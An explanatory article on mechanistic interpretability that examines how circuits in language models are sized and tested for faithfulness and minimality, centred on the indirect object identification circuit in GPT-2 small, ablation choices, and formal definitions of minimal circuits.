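# Minimality tests and the trade-off between size and faithfulness in discovered circuits

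## Circuits, ablation, and how size and faithfulness are measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Much of the work on language models is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence.

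The claim is informative only if the subset is small, since the whole model trivially reproduces its own behaviour. But smaller subsets tend to reproduce the behaviour less well, so anyone who proposes a circuit has to justify its size. Researchers commonly check whether a circuit is too large in two ways. One is to remove its components one at a time and see whether performance changes. The other is to find circuits of many sizes and plot how closely each matches the model. Both rely on the same few measurements, which are harder to get right than they look.

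The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

### The model as a graph

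GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

Attention heads and MLP blocks do this work. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Its query and key inputs determine which positions it copies from, and its value input determines what it copies. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

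Every component only adds to the stream, so a late component reads the sum of everything the earlier ones wrote. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write out that sum term by term, which turns the model into a graph. The components are its nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output.

Edges far outnumber nodes because a component can read from many earlier ones. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. A head in the last layer has three separate inputs, each of which can read from 144 sources (143 earlier components plus the initial encoding), so 432 edges lead into that head. The whole model has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

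Other ways of constructing the graph give different totals, so a circuit's size as a percentage means little unless the reader knows what was counted. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each token position its own copy of every component, and GPT-2 small then has roughly 590,000 edges on an average IOI sentence. Counting nodes separately at each position also changes the percentage. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, which is 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of its pairs of head and token position.

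### Running part of a model

To test a circuit, researchers leave its parts working and ablate the rest of the model, which means overwriting the other parts with values that carry no information about the input. For a circuit made of edges, Bhaskar and colleagues first run the full model on an altered sentence and store every component's output. Then they run the model on the original sentence. Each component still receives a sum of contributions from earlier components, but only the edges in the circuit carry values computed in the current run, while every other edge carries the stored value from the altered sentence. The final output of this second run is the circuit's output.

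Ablating an edge is more precise than ablating a node. It changes what a single later component receives, so a head can pass its real output to one component and a replacement to another, whereas ablating a node sends the replacement to every later component.

The replacement value matters a great deal, as the IOI sentence shows. Wang and colleagues found several heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Suppose one of these heads lies outside the circuit under test.

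Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This removes the name and everything else the head contributed, including the general signal that some name should come next and any constant offset that later layers depend on. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary output value, and found the results noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to". This removes information about any particular name but keeps the information that a name belongs there, because that is constant across the sentences.

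Counterfactual ablation uses the head's output on one paired sentence, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right ending is now "John", and that is the name the head delivers. So the ablated head does more than stop helping: it pushes towards the wrong answer. (Papers also use the names resample ablation, interchange ablation and activation patching, sometimes with a randomly drawn altered sentence instead of a matched one.)

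Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate that last difference with a task in which a model names an athlete's sport out of three. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it was right about a third of the time, which is chance. When they used values from an altered prompt instead, it was right 0% of the time, because the altered prompt always featured an athlete from a different sport.

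Researchers disagree on which value to use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, favour counterfactual values because a component actually takes them on some input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation, arguing that it yields much more complete circuits than activation patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but concedes that zero is arbitrary and repeats those experiments with mean ablation.

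### Scoring the match

The usual score for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit's average was within 0.46 of the model's, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

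A plain percentage ignores what the model scores with nothing left in the circuit. Normalised faithfulness corrects for that:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score, usually the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The value of f is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the empty circuit and 1 when it scores the same as the full model.

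In an invented example, the full model scores 3.6. The score falls to −3.4 when everything is replaced by counterfactual values, because the model is then in effect running on the sentence that ends in "John". A circuit that scores 2.9 has f = (2.9 + 3.4) / (3.6 + 3.4) = 0.90, although the plain ratio 2.9 / 3.6 is 0.81. A second circuit that scores 4.3 has f = 7.7 / 7.0 = 1.10.

A circuit can outperform the full model if it omits components that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the correct name. The excess can be large. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports f = 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, a small model. Adding more components to the circuit brought f slowly, though not steadily, towards 1. If the aim is to explain the model, the better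 circuit is the one with f closer to 1, even if another circuit has a higher f.

The logit difference also covers only two tokens out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while KL divergence compares the whole output distribution. It is the sum of p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t)) over all possible next tokens t, where p(t) is the model's probability for t and q(t) is the circuit's. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

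The two measures can disagree. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 48%, "John" 2% and all other words together 50%, while the circuit gives 72%, 3% and 25%. "Mary" is 24 times as probable as "John" in both, so the logit difference is the same and f = 1. But the KL divergence is about 0.14 (using natural logarithms and assuming the other words keep their relative proportions), because the circuit gives the other words half the probability that the model does.

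*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a KL divergence of 0.078 for a 262-edge circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit is for the Greater-Than task, which is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. It put 72 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 84 for the full model.

Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit, faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and give a formal test for each. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything that the model uses for the task, including parts that duplicate one another. It is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task.

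### Size against faithfulness

Bhaskar and colleagues report a circuit's size as sparsity, the share of the model's edges that the circuit leaves out. Sparsity equals 1 − |C| / |G|, where |C| is the number of edges in the circuit and |G| is the number in the model. A circuit of 325 edges in the 32,491-edge graph has a sparsity of 99%.

Most discovery methods have a setting that makes the circuit larger or smaller. Run one method at a series of sizes on one model and task, plot faithfulness against size, and the result is that method's faithfulness curve. The frontier is a related idea, but it concerns individual circuits, whatever method produced them. One circuit dominates another if it is at least as small and at least as faithful, and strictly better on one of the two. The frontier consists of the circuits that no other known circuit dominates. Here are five invented circuits for the same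 task:

| Circuit | Edges | Sparsity | Faithfulness f | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 99.7% | 0.55 | yes |
| B | 300 | 99.1% | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 400 | 98.8% | 0.72 | no: B is smaller and more faithful |
| D | 1,000 | 96.9% | 0.93 | yes |
| E | 1,500 | 95.4% | 0.93 | no: D is smaller and equally faithful |

On these two criteria, there is no reason to prefer C or E. The table isn't enough to choose among A, B and D, because that requires deciding whether 0.13 of faithfulness is worth 700 more edges. The frontier is also provisional. If a better search found a circuit with 250 edges and f = 0.95, B and D would no longer be on it.

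### How the ablation changes the answer

In 2024 Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's measured faithfulness varies with how the ablation is done, though the discussion so far has treated it as a fixed number. They listed six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement value to use, and whether to ablate at every token position or only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. No two of the seven earlier studies they checked had made the same six choices.

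Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation choices for the IOI circuit. Its faithfulness score of 87% came from mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions, but Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, still at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%, which is awkward because this version of the test corresponds most closely to the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they replaced means with values from individual altered sentences (clearly for nodes, not significantly for edges) and when they ablated at every position.

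The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher percentages. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. So the circuit matches the model on average but often differs from it on individual prompts.

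The choice of ablation can change the correct circuit itself, as well as its measured faithfulness. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that a tool called Tracr compiled from a written program, so its workings are fully known. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. The model uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only for the position of each token. Positions are the same in the original and altered inputs, so replacing the edge's value with its value from the altered input doesn't change the output, and the smallest faithful circuit omits the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the smallest faithful circuit has to include the edge.

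This had already misled people. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* graded three search methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the methods searched with counterfactual values, and all three seemed to fall short. Miller and colleagues used all three methods to score edges and graded them against the circuit that counterfactual ablation requires, which all three recovered perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines what the task is. The edge belongs in the circuit only if working out token positions is part of the task.

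The later benchmark MIB pairs every test item with a fixed counterfactual, the same for every method, and Mueller and colleagues cite the 2024 result as their reason for this. Their results also show how much error can rise when circuits are found with one kind of ablation and evaluated with another. They ran one edge-ranking method on IOI in GPT-2 small with three kinds of ablation, then evaluated all the resulting circuits with counterfactual values. On an error score where 0 is best, circuits found with counterfactual ablation got 0.03, those found with means got 0.29, and those found with specially optimised constants got 0.30. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove counterfactual ablation finds better circuits in general, since only the counterfactual circuits were evaluated with the same kind of ablation used to find them.

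A shared ablation convention makes methods comparable, but the circuits still depend on that convention. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) sized its circuits with counterfactual ablation and then tested them under mean ablation on a Python documentation-completion task. Two of the circuits dropped to an accuracy of 0.00, while a third, from a different model, still scored 0.92. A circuit's mechanism may depend less on such choices than its size does. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, compared four ways of building the counterfactual and found that the choice affected the circuit's compactness more than its underlying mechanism.

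## Testing one head at a time: the indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to show that each of the 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit belongs there. Removing one head and checking whether the score drops is a poor test of this in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three heads that normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. So their test removes some heads first and then measures whether removing one more makes a difference.

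### The seven classes of heads

The circuit finds the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discards the name that occurs twice, and then outputs the one that is left. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", they look back to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
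| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | They copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | They use that copied information to detect the same repetition |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | They carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
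| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | They push against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | They take over the copying when the Name Movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

The last class, the backup heads, is the most loosely defined. After removing the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues took every head that had a direct effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class. They call the choice arbitrary. Only four of the eight heads behave much like Name Movers. Among the others, head 11.2 attends mostly to the first "John" and pushes towards "John", while head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and pushes against it. They also say that the exact choice of backup heads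 makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, which raises the question of how each of the eight could be necessary.

### The minimality test

Let F(C) be the average logit difference of the circuit C on IOI sentences, with every head outside C mean-ablated, and let C \ K be the circuit without the heads in K. Wang and colleagues call C minimal if, for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C for which this minimality score is large:

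|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

In practice this means removing K and measuring the score, then removing v as well and measuring again. The size of the change counts and its direction doesn't. (The formula in the main text of the paper contains a misprint. This is the version that accompanies the plotted results.)

Wang and colleagues explain the purpose of K with a toy model that has two identical chains of components running in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. Removing any single component changes nothing, because the other chain still works, so no component looks necessary when tested alone, although removing all of them would destroy the behaviour. If K is the whole second chain, removing it makes every component in the first necessary. The circuit with both chains therefore passes the test, as does a circuit with only one, since K can be empty.

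A head is unconditionally necessary if removing it alone changes the score, and conditionally necessary if removing it changes the score after some set K of other heads has been removed. Because K can be empty, every unconditionally necessary head is also conditionally necessary at the same threshold, but the reverse doesn't hold. The IOI test requires only conditional necessity.

Methods that score heads in the intact model tend to leave out backup heads. *Circuit Condensation*, which further trains a model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, produced an IOI circuit with all three Name Movers but only five of the eight backup heads. The paper suggests that rankings computed on the intact model give backup heads little weight because these heads mostly act after the Name Movers are removed.

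### How the 26 heads scored

Wang and colleagues list a set K and two scores for each of the 26 heads. The table shows nine of these heads and gives the change as a percentage of the full model's logit difference, which is 3.56.

| Head | Class | K | Score without K | Score without K and the head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | −37% |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | −22% |
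| 5.9 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | −21% |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +26% |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | −10% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +6% |
| 11.2 | Backup | Name Movers and other backups | 1.37 | 0.95 | −12% |
| 9.0 | Backup | Name Movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | −1% |
| 11.9 | Backup | Name Movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | −1% |

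The case for head 0.1 is strong because, once the other two Duplicate Token Heads are gone, removing it lowers the circuit's score by more than a third of the full model's score. The evidence for heads 9.0 and 11.9 is weak, since each changes the score by only 0.04. Wang and colleagues count them as passing because every head has an effect of at least 1%, but they didn't set that threshold beforehand, and 1% is just where the lowest scores fall. They acknowledge that some heads contribute little. Their table has no error bars, so it's hard to say how far 0.04 is from noise.

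Head 9.6 is odder because the circuit does better without it once the other two Name Movers are gone. It passes only because the test takes the absolute value of the change in performance. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but another of their findings suggests a reason. After they removed all three Name Movers from the model, the two negative heads opposed the right answer less, and 10.7 even began to support it. Removing 9.6 may therefore reduce the opposition to the right answer more than the support for it.

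The minimality scores also depend on the order in which heads are removed. The test removes nine of the eleven Name Mover and backup heads in one sequence: 9.9, 10.0, 9.6, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7. With each removal, the circuit's score moves from 2.62 to 2.26, 1.91, 2.11, 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and finally 0.81. A head's minimality score is the size of the change when it is removed. Head 11.2 gets 0.42, which is more than any of the three Name Movers. But the test measured 11.2 in a circuit that had already lost seven heads, so its higher score doesn't show that it matters more to GPT-2 small than they do.

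The first score listed for head 9.9 is inconsistent with the paper's faithfulness result. K is empty for this head, so the score should be that of the whole circuit, which is 3.10 in the faithfulness result (0.46 below the model) but 2.62 in the table. This difference of 0.48 is larger than the minimality scores of 15 of the 26 heads. The two scores in each row of the table may still be comparable with each other, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely on the smallest minimality scores.

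### What it costs to choose K by hand

For most heads, Wang and colleagues let K be the rest of the head's class. Where that gave too small an effect, they looked for a K that gave a larger one. For two of the four Induction Heads, 5.8 and 5.9, they used the negative heads as K, although those heads do a different job. The test permits this because it only requires that some K with a large enough effect exists.

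That makes it almost impossible to show that a head fails. There are 25 other heads in the circuit, so each head has 2²⁵ possible sets, about 34 million. A head passes if any one of them works, so showing that it fails would mean trying them all. Searching many sets also tends to raise the score, because with noisy measurements some set will produce a sizeable change by luck. These problems matter a good deal for a head that passes at 1%, but not much for head 0.1, whose K is the obvious one and whose effect is large.

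A fixed rule for choosing K removes some of the discretion. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a study of how language models keep track of entities in a text, kept the conditional test but couldn't use whole classes, because some were so large that no single head could restore performance once the rest were removed. For each head v, the study ranked every other head in the class by how much removing v lowers performance once that other head has been removed, and built K from up to the top 30% of the ranking. Other researchers can repeat this procedure, unlike a choice made by eye. But it still picks the conditions under which v looks most important, so it does little to reduce the bias towards passing.

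A high score also doesn't show that a head does the job its label describes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by ablating heads together. In its IOI tests, removing the Name Movers and the eight documented backups left accuracy at 0.714, while removing the Name Movers and eight heads selected by another ranking method, AtP*, left it at 0.180. The larger drop doesn't show that the AtP* heads are backups, since removing heads that supply the Name Movers with information would also lower accuracy. The paper therefore judges a selection by how closely its removal reproduces the effect of removing the documented heads.

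### Objections to the test

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván, two participants in a 2023–24 research training programme, constructed small artificial circuits on which these tests give strange results. In one, node A does the whole task by itself, a second node always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and the model adds the three outputs. The constants cancel, so the model gets the right answer. Removing only one of the constant nodes changes the sum and drops the score from 1 to 0, so each passes the minimality test. Removing both leaves the score at 1, so the three-node circuit and A alone both count as minimal.

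This example relies on zero ablation, which Niels and Iván assume for simplicity. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a node's output with its average. If the node also outputs −1 on the sentences that supply the average, nothing would change, and the node would fail the test, as it should. But the objection still holds if the two nodes output opposite values that vary from sentence to sentence. Mean-ablating either one then does damage, while removing both is still harmless.

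The real circuit behaves similarly. All 26 heads pass the test individually, yet Wang and colleagues also built a 13-head version, without any backup or negative heads, whose average score is within 0.1 of the model's. So half the heads can be removed together without making the circuit less faithful on average. The best defence of the test is that, despite the name "minimality", it was meant to catch heads with no part in the task, not to find the smallest faithful circuit. A backup head does have a part, at least when other heads fail.

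Niels and Iván propose testing every subset of the circuit as well as every node. For 26 heads that means about 67 million subsets, not counting the choices of K for each. Exhaustive testing is feasible for very small circuits, and *Circuit Condensation* did it for 19 circuits of at most 13 edges. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset. Of the other eight, seven had one to three more edges than they needed, which isn't negligible in circuits that size. So the problem does occur in trained models, though it was limited in these cases.

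Another objection is that a harmful node can pass the test. The circuit made of A and the −1 node, without the +1 node, scores 0. Removing the −1 node raises the score to 1, a large enough change for the node to pass.

The absolute value is easier to defend here than for head 9.6. An explanation of GPT-2 small has to include its negative heads, so a test that kept only helpful heads would omit part of the mechanism. The faithfulness test already rejects the artificial circuit, which scores 0 where the model scores 1.

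Whether a circuit counts as minimal can also depend on how finely someone draws the graph. The full circuit is minimal when the −1 and +1 nodes are separate, but not when they are merged into one, because removing the merged node changes nothing. Niels and Iván point out that this is backwards, since a finer graph should expose more removable parts. Minimality, like circuit size, only makes sense relative to a particular graph, but that doesn't explain why the finer graph makes unnecessary nodes look necessary. Testing groups of nodes would fix this as well, because the merged node is a group of two in the finer graph.

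Their remaining complaints are about completeness. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checking that the two scores stay close.

- The test only ever removes parts of the circuit, so it can't identify a component that ought to be added. It can still reveal that something is missing, because the model keeps its outside components throughout and will outperform the circuit if one of them is a backup.
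- If the set of removed heads is empty, the test is the same as the faithfulness test, so an unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete. Reporting the two results separately deals with most of this.
- A circuit with a superfluous, harmful node can count as incomplete and become complete when the node goes. The score really measures any mismatch with the model, so "incomplete" is a misleading word for a high one.
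- A complete circuit has to contain every backup head. Niels and Iván regard this as a design decision with arguments on both sides. Someone who wants to know what the model does on ordinary inputs could leave the backups out, while someone who wants to predict what happens after an intervention needs them.

### Later versions of the test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned minimality into a statistical test. They added random paths to a circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the added edges. They then checked whether removing each of the circuit's own edges changed the score more than most of those removals did, correcting for testing many edges. The IOI circuit failed the test, and they could remove about 20% of its edges with little loss of faithfulness.

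Van Breda and Acar (2026) use a test without K in *Explaining the Explainer*. They studied a transformer that writes equations to fit numerical data, and looked for the components that make it produce a particular operator, such as sine. They count a component as necessary if, after it is removed from the circuit, performance differs from the full model's by at least a chosen tolerance of 0.1.

Comparing with the full model can make a component count as necessary even if it contributes little, because a faithful circuit may already score almost 0.1 below the model. Suppose the model's accuracy is 1.00 and the circuit's is 0.91. A component that contributes only 0.01 counts as necessary, since removing it brings the circuit down to 0.90. But in a circuit that scores 1.00, a component that contributes 0.05 doesn't count. Comparing with the intact circuit, as Wang and colleagues do when K is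 empty, would avoid this problem.

Without K, the test also rejects redundant components, which the IOI test accepts. If two components can each do the same job, neither is necessary while the other is present, so a circuit that contains both fails until one is removed.

Van Breda and Acar don't report minimality scores in their main results because their search already enforces minimality. It looks for the smallest set of components that meets the performance targets, then tries to remove the remaining components one by one. Passing a minimality test is therefore not independent evidence for a circuit found this way. It also doesn't imply that the circuit is small, since theirs take up between 40% and 78% of the model. They also tried starting from the full model and removing components one at a time until no further removal was acceptable. This generally produced larger circuits than their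 own search, which they attribute to early removals that ruled out better solutions.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models with three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads that they call readers retrieve the label that matches a new sentence. About two dozen others, called brakes, push against the most recent label. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

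Removing 20 readers together lowered the score by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing the most important reader alone lowered it by only 0.09. Removing 24 brakes together raised the score by 1.39, while removing any one of them raised it by at most 0.13. Gao and Gao conclude that no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact network, and they describe populations of heads instead of a minimal set.

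That conclusion depends partly on the threshold. They compare the single-head effects with a score of 1.3 nats, and the strongest reader accounts for about 7% of it. Wang and colleagues accepted heads at 1%, and only after removing others. By that standard, the strongest reader would pass even without removing any other heads (an empty K).

A single head might seem dispensable because other heads take over its work, as the backups do in IOI, or because it is one small contributor among many. The figures for the readers are compatible with the second explanation. If removing each of the twenty heads alone caused a loss of 0.037, those losses would add up to the joint loss of 0.74 without any backup. Gao and Gao found that no head writes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a score of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. When they removed seventeen of the twenty readers and amplified the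 remaining three fourfold, the loss on one set of labels shrank only from 0.89 to 0.46, which suggests that the missing heads carried information the other three lacked.

They did not run the conditional test, which would help here. If the readers' contributions add up, removing one reader should lower performance by about the same amount whether the others are intact or already removed. The drop should be larger with the others removed if the readers compensate for one another.

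## Four definitions of a minimal circuit, and what can be proved

A circuit can be minimal in other senses than the one that Wang and colleagues test for. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four. Each starts from a yes-or-no criterion for faithfulness, such as scoring within 0.5 of the full model, and applies only to circuits that meet it. From weakest to strongest:

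- Quasi-minimal: at least one part is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit becomes unfaithful without it.
- Locally minimal: every part is a breaking point.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of parts, whatever its size, makes the circuit unfaithful.
- Cardinal-minimal: no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer parts.

A nonempty circuit that meets one of these definitions also meets the weaker ones. Van Breda and Acar's necessity test checks for local minimality. Niels and Iván propose testing every subset of a circuit, which amounts to requiring subset-minimality.

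### A model with five parts

A hypothetical model with parts a, b, c, d and e shows how the four definitions differ. Its score starts at 3 if a is present or if d and e are both present, and at 0 otherwise. Part b adds 2 and part c subtracts 2. The full model scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and a circuit is faithful if its score is within 0.5 of that. Every circuit in the table scores exactly 3.

| Circuit | What happens without some of its parts | Strongest definition it meets |
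|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | Without a, b or c, the score is 0, 1 or 5; without d, it is still 3 | quasi-minimal |
| {a, b, c} | Every single removal breaks it, but without both b and c it still scores 3 | locally minimal |
| {d, e} | Without either or both, the score is 0, but {a} is smaller | subset-minimal |
| {a} | Without a, the score is 0, and no faithful circuit is smaller | cardinal-minimal |

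Quasi-minimality is so weak that even the full model meets it, since removing b alone drops the score to 1. Local minimality is stronger, but a locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. In {a, b, c}, b and c look necessary only because each cancels the other, like the two constant nodes in Niels and Iván's example. Nothing can be removed from {d, e}, so pruning it would not reveal that a alone does the same job.

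(Hadad and colleagues use a different example, a network whose six parts are combined by exclusive-or. Readers who look it up should know that the five-part circuit they call only quasi-minimal is in fact locally minimal, because removing any one of its parts changes the output. Adding the sixth part, which always outputs 0, gives the example they needed.)

All five parts of the invented model together pass the test of Wang and colleagues. For b and c, the set K of parts removed beforehand can be empty, because removing either one changes the score by 2. For a, K can be {d}, because the score is 3 without d and 0 without both d and a. For d and e, K can be {a}, and removing either one then lowers the score from 3 to 0. The smallest of these changes is two thirds of the model's score, so the circuit doesn't pass because of a lenient threshold. Yet the five-part circuit isn't even locally minimal,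 and the smallest faithful circuit has one part. A circuit that includes its own backups can be free of irrelevant parts, but it is never as small as possible.

### Removing parts one at a time

The simplest search starts from the full model and ablates the parts one at a time in a fixed order, leaving each one out permanently if the remaining circuit is still faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the remaining circuit is quasi-minimal at some point during a single pass, and that repeating the pass until no part can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit. For n parts, a single pass takes n faithfulness checks, while the repeated version can take about n²/2.

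In the five-part model, the circuit that the search finds depends on the order in which it tests the parts. Testing them in the order e, d, c, b, a removes e and d and leaves {a, b, c}. If the search tests a first, it removes a, because d and e can compensate for its absence, and ends at {b, c, d, e}. No order reaches {a}, because b and c can only be removed together and the search removes one part at a time.

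A binary search takes far fewer checks, about log₂ n, but guarantees only quasi-minimality. It starts by removing the first half of the list at once, then tries removing a longer stretch if the remaining circuit is faithful and a shorter one if it isn't. With the order e, a, b, c, d, the search tries removing e and a together (score 0), then e alone (score 3), and stops at {a, b, c, d}. It has found a breaking point, a, but hasn't checked whether the circuit needs d.

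### Certifying a circuit for a whole region of inputs

These searches are only as reliable as their faithfulness check, which normally covers only the inputs tested. Hadad and colleagues replace that check with a proof. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and pass it to α,β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on a neural network's outputs. The program tries to prove that, for every input within a small distance of a given image, the circuit's raw score for the correct class stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's. A successful proof does not cover inputs outside that region.

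The experiments used four small vision networks, with circuits made of neurons or convolutional filters (small pattern detectors). Each circuit covers only three images and the inputs close to them, far less than a task like IOI does. The table compares a single-pass search that checks just the three images with one that certifies every removal.

| Network | Parts | Average size, images only | Average size, certified | Images-only circuits that hold across the region | Average time, images only | Average time, certified |
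|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

(The paper also gives the size of the digit network as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

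The certified circuits all hold across their regions by construction, but the ordinary ones rarely do. In the digit network, about four out of five ordinary circuits fail somewhere within a change of 0.01 per pixel. The certified circuits in the table are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, but the difference depends on the region. When each pixel could change by 0.05, certified circuits in the digit network averaged 28.8 of the 34 neurons, while ordinary circuits still averaged 12.6 and none of them held.

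A second kind of certificate fixes the image and lets the ablated parts take any values the network would give them on nearby images. It is meant to catch circuits that work only with one particular replacement value. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard, depending on the network.

This is a weak form of ablation, however. A nearby image is almost identical to the original, so an ablated part still carries most of its information about the input. That probably explains why the certified circuits for MNIST were smaller (17.0 neurons on average) than those found with zero ablation (20.0). In one run of a later experiment that combined both certificates, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed. Hadad and colleagues excluded that case, but it suggests that the regions were too small to test whether the network needs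 a part.

### When adding parts can't do harm

The one-at-a-time search misses {a} because b and c are harmful only when one is present without the other. This can't happen if the faithfulness criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The criterion in the five-part model isn't monotonic, since {a} scores 3 but {a, b} scores 5.

Hadad and colleagues prove that under a monotonic criterion a single pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit. If the pass returned a circuit C with a smaller faithful circuit inside it, C would have some part that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tested that part, the whole smaller circuit was still in place. What remained without the part therefore contained a faithful circuit and, by monotonicity, was faithful itself. The search would then have removed the part, so it could not be in C.

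Combining the two certificates gives a monotonic criterion. The circuit must stay faithful for every input in one region and for every value that the ablated parts can take over a region at least as large. Putting an ablated part back then keeps the circuit faithful, because doing so only selects a case that the certificate already covers.

This requires a stricter definition of faithfulness. In the five-part model, suppose that b can contribute anything from 0 to 2 when ablated, and c anything from −2 to 0. Then {a} can score anywhere from 1 to 5 and is no longer faithful, and the smallest faithful circuit is {a, b, c}. The new criterion counts both b and c as necessary, which resolves the puzzle about them.

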